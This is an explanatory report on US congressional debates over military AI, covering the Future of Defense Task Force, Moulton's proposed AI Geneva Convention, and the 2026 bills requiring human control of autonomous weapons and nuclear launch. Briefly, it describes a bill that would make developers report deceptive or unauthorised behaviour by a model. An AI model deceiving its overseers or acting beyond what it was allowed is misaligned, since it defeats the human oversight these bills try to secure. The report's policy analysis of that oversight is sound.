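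The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) concluded that China was the greatest long-term threat to the United States and that the Pentagon should put new technology ahead of maintaining old weapons. It called for an effort modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the AI race. Moulton called it "a race we have to win and that we are currently losing", according to *Pentagon Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns*, a news story republished by his office. Route Fifty's *Pentagon needs more aggressive attitude on AI, lawmakers say* (2020) reported that Banks, a Republican speaking near the end of Trump's first term, said "we've done too little in four years" to change attitudes in the Pentagon.

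The report also called for a global treaty on civilian and military AI, in the tradition of the Geneva Conventions and the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons. Democracies would lead the drafting, but every country developing AI would be asked to sign. The parties could amend the treaty as the technology changed.

In March 2022 Moulton and Banks sent HASC's leaders a scorecard. The Future of Defense Task Force (2022) rated 14 of its 55 detailed recommendations as fully or nearly fully carried out, 34 as partly carried out or started, and 7 as stalled. The recommendations on AI did worse than the rest:

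| Recommendation | Rating in March 2022 | Evidence for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before funding any major weapons programme | Started | The FY2022 NDAA ordered a report on autonomy in major weapons |
| Make every new major programme ready for AI | Not carried out | No proposal in Congress |
| Improve the Pentagon's ability to evaluate mature technology | Partly carried out | The FY2022 NDAA told the Pentagon to recruit software specialists for its procurement staff |
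| Lead the creation of a global AI treaty | Started | The Pentagon's ethics guidelines, European Union rules and a nonbinding UNESCO agreement |

Moulton and Banks were assessing their own work, and their rating for the treaty looks generous, because neither the EU rules nor the Pentagon's guidelines started a negotiation on military AI. The EU rules were still a proposal in March 2022, and the version that became law in 2024 exempts military uses. The Pentagon's guidelines bind only the Pentagon.

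Fourteen months later, Moulton was much less satisfied. He said in a GBH radio interview, *Unregulated AI in the military could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons* (2023), that the Pentagon had "done almost nothing" since the 2020 report. This was a little harsh, since the Pentagon had reissued Directive 3000.09 that January and the State Department had published a nonbinding declaration on military AI in February. But no treaty was close, and the Pentagon still did not have to consider an AI alternative before buying a major weapon.

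### Moulton's case for an AI Geneva Convention

Moulton wants far more AI in the military. At a late 2022 event covered in DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption — and more restraint*, he said every new weapons system should include AI or be able to add it. He also wanted more pilotless aircraft and pointed to simulated dogfights in which AI had beaten human pilots.

At the same event he warned that AI weapons were on course to become more dangerous than atomic weapons. He argued that the United States would restrain its own weapons whatever other countries did, because it cares about civilian deaths. He thought China cared less and would build weapons with fewer limits, which would probably be more lethal. Without common rules, the United States would be at a disadvantage, so on this view a treaty serves its military interests as well as its moral ones.

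On May 30, 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a public warning about extinction from AI. The same day, in The Cipher Brief's *We Need an AI Geneva Convention, Says Rep. Moulton*, Moulton named two main fears. One was "AI that kills without human, and therefore moral, decision making". The other was AI programmed to ignore the laws of war, including the duty to limit civilian casualties. He also worried that people might not take the warnings seriously until the world had suffered a terrible disaster.

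A government indifferent to civilian deaths has little reason to sign or keep such a treaty. Moulton answered this objection by noting that rival powers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and that armies have not used blinding lasers, although he said they are relatively easy to make. The laser ban is the better comparison, because countries agreed to it in 1995, before such weapons were in wide use. Fear of retaliation has probably done at least as much as any treaty to restrain nuclear powers.

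Verification is a harder problem, as one of Moulton's own examples shows. He told GBH to imagine Russian President Vladimir Putin with a robot designed to spare civilians that would "kill everything in its path" once someone turned off a switch. Inspectors can count missiles and monitor uranium plants, but they would struggle to tell a restrained robot from an unrestrained one if the only difference was a software setting that its owner could change in seconds. A treaty could still set a standard and create consequences for violations once they were discovered, but it would be much weaker than the nuclear agreements he admires.

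His example of a weapon under human control, the Patriot air-defence system, is also not very reassuring. He described it as mostly autonomous but said a person still has to press the button. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after the system mistook friendly planes for missiles. An operator with a few seconds to decide may accept the system's identification without questioning it.

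At home, Moulton has favoured narrow rules. He told both GBH and The Cipher Brief that the government could not keep up with all of AI and should concentrate on the most dangerous uses, including war. He doubted that central Pentagon rules would help and had been privately encouraging the heads of the armed services to adopt AI without waiting for such rules. That could well speed up adoption, but if each service builds systems in its own way, the Pentagon will find it harder to hold them all to the standards that Moulton wants other countries to accept.

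By July 2026, when he was running for the Senate, Moulton had moved towards broader regulation. He told local reporters that he supported state-by-state AI laws, with federal rules in the long run (Cambridge Day, 2026). He also said that the generation that would live with AI for decades should write the policy. Ed Markey, the 80-year-old incumbent, beat him in the September primary by roughly 65 per cent to 35 (Lee, 2026, *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*). Moulton gave up his House seat to run, so he leaves Congress in January.

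In June he had voted against the FY2027 NDAA in committee. In his statement, *Moulton Votes No on NDAA Passage in House Armed Services Committee* (Office of Rep. Seth Moulton, 2026), he objected to the size of the budget, the war in Iran and Hegseth's leadership. He also complained that the bill "flatly refuses to divest from the old technology", much as the task force had six years earlier. His office listed five provisions as successes, including a report on the cost of the war and $8 million for a research laboratory, but none was a rule on AI.

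### Mike Gallagher

Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and former Marine, became chair of HASC's cyber and innovation subcommittee and of a new select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023. Moulton, Wittman, Khanna and Banks also served on the select committee, so it brought together many of the House members most interested in military technology.

At the select committee's first hearing, Gallagher described the contest with the Chinese Communist Party as existential. Much of his work there aimed to keep American money and technology out of China's military. In February 2024 the committee reported that five American venture capital firms had put at least $3 billion into Chinese technology companies, more than half of it into AI. He also led the bill that became law in April 2024 and required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

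Rounds mainly wants to respond to China by building faster. Gallagher's committee also tried to slow China down, which affects safety differently. A longer US lead would give American developers more time to test a model before a rival catches up, but they may also use that time to race each other, and restrictions can make China less willing to negotiate limits. Gallagher devoted far more of his committees' attention to Chinese misuse of AI than to the chance that American systems might fail or escape control.

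Gallagher, a former chairman of the House's main AI subcommittee, resigned from the House in April 2024 and joined Palantir that August to lead its defence business. Palantir, one of the largest companies in the market the subcommittee oversees, sells the Pentagon software that uses AI to help commanders find and choose targets. The law bars former House members from lobbying Congress for a year, but the ban does not cover dealings with the Pentagon. Gallagher's views on China long predate the job, so the move does not show that he held them for gain.

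### Rob Wittman

Wittman, a Virginia Republican, has concentrated on getting new technology to the military faster. In March 2024 he and Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, founded the House Defense Modernization Caucus. The caucus wants the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology and to help firms cross the "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and a contract large enough to sustain the firm. Defense Daily's *Kelly and Cramer Found Senate Defense Modernization Caucus* reported that Senators Mark Kelly and Kevin Cramer then formed a counterpart in the Senate.

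Like the AI caucuses, it cannot write law. Wittman's formal power comes from chairing the Tactical Air and Land Forces subcommittee, which oversees combat aircraft, including the drones that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. Some of the most important choices about autonomy in combat may therefore reach Congress as questions about aircraft purchases and bypass the subcommittee that handles AI.

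Faster buying can make the military safer if it replaces outdated software or gets a defensive system into service before an attack. It can also reduce the Pentagon's control, because the government usually buys commercial products under something close to the seller's normal licence, with fewer rights to technical data. For AI, that could leave the Pentagon's testers with less access to the model than they need.

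### Ro Khanna

Khanna, a California Democrat, represents much of Silicon Valley, including the headquarters of Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia. He has been the senior Democrat on the cyber and innovation subcommittee since 2023. If he stays there, he is well placed to become its chairman in January.

Khanna supports regulating AI but has opposed at least one major attempt. In August 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He thought the bill would be ineffective and would hurt small businesses and innovation. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or at least $10 million to adapt, which weakens the complaint about small firms. Still, some feared that large developers would stop sharing their models freely. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

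Khanna's biggest fight over the FY2027 NDAA was about Israel. Section 219 of the House bill would expand cooperation on defence technology between the American and Israeli militaries and integrate their work more closely. Khanna and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed an amendment to remove it, but the House Rules Committee did not allow a debate or a vote, according to Legis1. Both men then opposed the whole bill, which the House passed in July by 216 to 212.

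Because the Rules Committee blocked the amendment, there is no record of how many members agreed with them. The vote on the bill is a poor measure of support for the amendment, since most Democrats opposed the bill and had several other reasons to do so. The episode also shows that a ranking member can do little when the majority controls which amendments reach the floor. Khanna's party takes over that control in January, but its leaders may not want a vote on Israel either.

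### How their fears compare

Moulton has been the most specific of the six about weapons. He fears machines that kill without a human decision and machines built to ignore the laws of war. Stefanik publicly argued for the commission on the basis of American leadership, while Gallagher's work centered on the danger of a stronger China. Langevin focused mostly on cyberattacks, and Wittman focused mostly on the risk of delay. Khanna is harder to categorize because he has publicly worried about both a badly designed AI law and sharing military technology with Israel.

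These concerns can conflict when the committee writes a bill. Members who fear delay want to remove steps from the buying process, but some of those steps are tests that could show a weapon is prone to hitting civilians. Moulton wanted both speed and limits but never fully explained how to achieve them together. Once he leaves, HASC will need someone else to keep raising the question.

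## Should the law require human control of autonomous weapons and nuclear launch?

Neither US law nor the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further human action once it is activated. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". An officer who sends a weapon into an area where it will probably find only enemy tanks may meet the standard without choosing any of the tanks.

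Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some types are exempt, such as ship defences that shoot down missiles while an operator watches, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent. The Pentagon can rewrite these rules without a vote in Congress.

Congress has so far mostly asked for information, through notices of changes and waivers and through yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the yearly reports must also cover weapons that are still under review or that officials rejected. The main report must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. The reports can help members ask better questions, but they don't give members the power to stop a weapon.

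### Nuclear launch

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a law to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. Their bill would have barred spending on any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress never enacted the bill, though some websites describe it as law.

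In the FY2025 NDAA, Congress adopted a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement contains no specific prohibition.

S. 4784, SASC's bill for FY2027, would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban would limit the military very little, since only the president can order a launch. It would still be useful because a future administration that wanted a faster, automatic response would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

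Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on SASC, wants a wider ban. Her bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would also forbid using AI to select nuclear targets. A president might have only minutes to choose among options that others had prepared. If an AI system drew up those options, the president would still make the decision but might have little idea why a particular city or base was on the list.

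A reasonable objection to Gillibrand's version is that it might also cover fairly ordinary planning software, because it relies on an existing legal definition of AI that includes machines making predictions or recommendations.

Neither ban addresses false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI warning system could make the same kind of mistake even if humans made every launch decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration addressed more of this danger by promising to keep a person involved in actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

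### What prompted the 2026 bills

In his January 2026 AI memo, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit, and Anthropic sued.

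Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts" was un-American and would discourage them from working with the government. His office included the statement in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), which announced a bill he wrote with Jack Reed, SASC's ranking member. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also linked the limits in SASC's bill to the dispute.

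The Pentagon and its critics could agree that a software supplier is a strange choice to set the rules of war. A limit in Anthropic's contract lasts only until the Pentagon finds another supplier, while a statute would apply whichever company built the model. No company would have to risk its business to enforce the statute.

The war with Iran made the question more urgent. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the military used Claude on the first day of the war. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part in a missile strike on a school near a military base, which killed 175 people, most of them young girls.

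The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on Maven, Palantir's targeting software, and on the officials behind it. The school had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound but no longer was by 2016, and Baker said Maven was working from old information. People had failed to update a database, he wrote, and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

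Then, on June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) also covered the order, which applied to national security agencies as well as the armed forces. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. If the Pentagon has issued one, it should have notified the armed services committees within 30 days.

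### How the bills differ

Democratic senators introduced most of their bills in the days around the memorandum. Mark Kelly of Arizona, a SASC member and former Navy pilot, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia on the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026. Coons and Reed called their bill the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026. Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act. Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026 dealt with design and safety requirements for weapons.

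| Bill | Lethal force | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Bars autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation | Bars the use of AI to launch them | Bars the use of AI for mass surveillance |
| Gillibrand | Bars autonomous weapons, with exceptions mainly for defence | Bars the use of AI for launch and for selecting targets | Bars specific uses of AI on Americans, such as tracking, risk scores and watchlists, with exceptions |
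| Kelly | Requires weapons that allow "ultimate human responsibility" | No provision | No provision |
| Coons-Reed | Requires two reviews; bars lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Bars the use of AI for the decision to launch | Requires a warrant for monitoring or tracking people, except where other law permits it |

Gillibrand's bill would change the most. Its exceptions would let autonomous weapons defend a base or a crewed ship against missiles and drones, but they cover only "materiel" targets, which the bill defines to exclude people. It would also require suppliers of the most advanced models to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, and deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by a model within seven days. The requirement to report model behaviour would cover much of what Rounds and Maria Cantwell wrote to the White House about in October.

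Kelly's bill sets the toughest test for a weapon before it enters service. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that can attack without human supervision, after testers had tried to jam and deceive it. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. However, the bill's design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several only "when appropriate given system design".

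The Coons-Reed bill sorts weapons into two levels by how dangerous a failure would be. The levels do not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a commander could not use them to determine what a person must do before a Level 2 weapon, the more dangerous kind, opens fire.

The surveillance limit in the Coons-Reed bill is also weaker than it first appears, because it exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". The dispute with Anthropic was partly about what the Pentagon could do within existing law, so the exemption may leave much of it unsettled.

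### What the Senate committee adopted

SASC took text from both Kelly and Coons-Reed. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit Kelly with the provision on human responsibility, while the Arms Control Association reports that the committee's language largely follows Coons-Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The wording supports the second account:

| Provision in SASC's bill | Closest source |
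|---|---|
| An instruction to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI | Coons-Reed |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Coons-Reed, repeating Directive 3000.09 |
| "Ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Kelly |
| Human supervision, means to intervene or stop an attack, and fail-safes for manual control | Kelly |
| Records of how a system selected its targets | Kelly |
| Testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt | Coons-Reed |
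| A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Kelly |
| Limits on nuclear launch and domestic surveillance | Coons-Reed |

The Coons-Reed bill supplied most of the review process and the prohibitions, and Kelly supplied most of the detail about what an operator must be able to see and do. The bill's contents page, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is consistent with this division. Section 1647 has the same heading as the main section of the Coons-Reed bill, and section 1653 separately covers human oversight of the use of force.

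The Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into the committee's draft. The text's instruction to use as much AI as is practicable probably helped, because it let members support limits without appearing to slow the military down. That instruction could also cause trouble later, since an official in a hurry could pursue it much more eagerly than the accompanying "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

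Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the reviews, privacy assessments and incident repository on behalf of an advocacy group. These measures need staff. SASC's bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

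Other sections of the bill would speed up the use of AI. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an order to set up systems for using AI agents "at scale and speed". Another section calls for an assessment of whether troops who rely on AI are losing skills, which matters for human control because an operator who has forgotten how to identify a target can't usefully supervise a machine that does it.

The House committee took up H.R. 8800 on June 4, the day Kelly introduced his bill and four days before Coons and Reed introduced theirs, so its members did not have the finished Coons-Reed text. House members had another chance to take up the issue in July, when the rules for debate allowed 320 floor amendments. But most of the 2026 bills on human control came from senators, so the Senate's negotiators will probably have to do most of the defending of these provisions.

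### Should Congress set limits or leave commanders free?

A statute has a clear advantage over the directive because an administration cannot quickly drop it. The June memorandum showed the risk of relying on a directive when it ordered a rewrite of the main rule on autonomous weapons with an emphasis on speed. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which gives members another reason not to rely on policy alone.

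Supporters of limits also want someone to be responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous weapons killed civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Reed hopes rules at home will help the country establish international norms, a goal Moulton shares.

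The main argument against requiring human control by law is that people can react too slowly. The bills already allow for this in missile defence. Coons-Reed exempts supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks, Gillibrand makes a similar exception, and Kelly's bill protects systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

The argument is harder to answer when it concerns weapons that attack. A drone flying through heavy jamming may lose contact with its operator just before it reaches a target. If the law required a human decision at that moment, an enemy could defeat the drone by blocking its signal. Kelly's bill calls for fail-safes that restore manual control under jamming, but these can't work on an uncrewed weapon without a link. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" allows exceptions, and the Pentagon could use it to avoid human control by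 designing weapons without a link.

An autonomous weapon might also be safer than a supervised one. The Coons-Reed bill would let the defence secretary exempt such a weapon after a review, unless one of the congressional defence committees objected within 30 days. This is a sensible idea, but the courts may strike down the committees' veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law.

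Definitions are another difficulty. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its existing terms rather than replace them. Officials can revise a directive whenever the technology changes, while Congress normally gets one chance a year to correct the NDAA. This is a good reason for Congress to put the purpose of the rules in statute and leave some technical detail to the Pentagon.

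Human approval also does not always ensure human control, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest. In Baker's account, the problem in the school strike was old data in a fast targeting process, and final approval by a person who saw the same data would not have prevented the strike.

For this reason, the record-keeping and monitoring rules in the Senate text could save more lives than its general standard of judgment. Investigators need records to learn why a system chose a target, and a repository of near misses could reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The Coons-Reed bill would also require the Pentagon to watch for changes in "data inputs" that could cause a failure, which is close to what Baker thinks went wrong in Iran.

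The case for banning nuclear launch without human control is very strong, since a ban would take away nothing commanders now use and could prevent an irreversible mistake. Requirements to test weapons and keep records are also easy to justify, because they leave commanders free to use a weapon once it has passed its tests. A rule that a person must approve every strike is harder to defend. Slotkin's bill comes closest to such a rule, and the Senate Armed Services Committee did not adopt it.

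### Where the FY2027 bill stands

SASC approved its bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, compared with 26 to 1 the year before. Kelly voted against it even though it contained his provision, saying, "We cannot write them another blank check." He objected to the $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump having gone to war with Iran without Congress.

The House passed H.R. 8800 on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Republican leaders had arranged for the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an unrelated elections bill, to be sent to the Senate with it. In the Senate, a vote to limit debate on taking up S. 4784 failed on July 14 by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records another motion to take up the bill on July 27.

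Leaders were still trying to produce a final bill in early December, which is later than usual but not alarming. Since FY1977, the NDAA has become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, around mid-November, and last year's took about a month longer.

Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and creating it requires legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would establish a similar command, so the committees have some leverage to insist on rules on human control in return.

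That leverage may not last. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by December 31 and send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. The officials wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Both defence bills expire when this Congress ends in January. Without a new law, the main rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons will remain Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can revise as it chooses.
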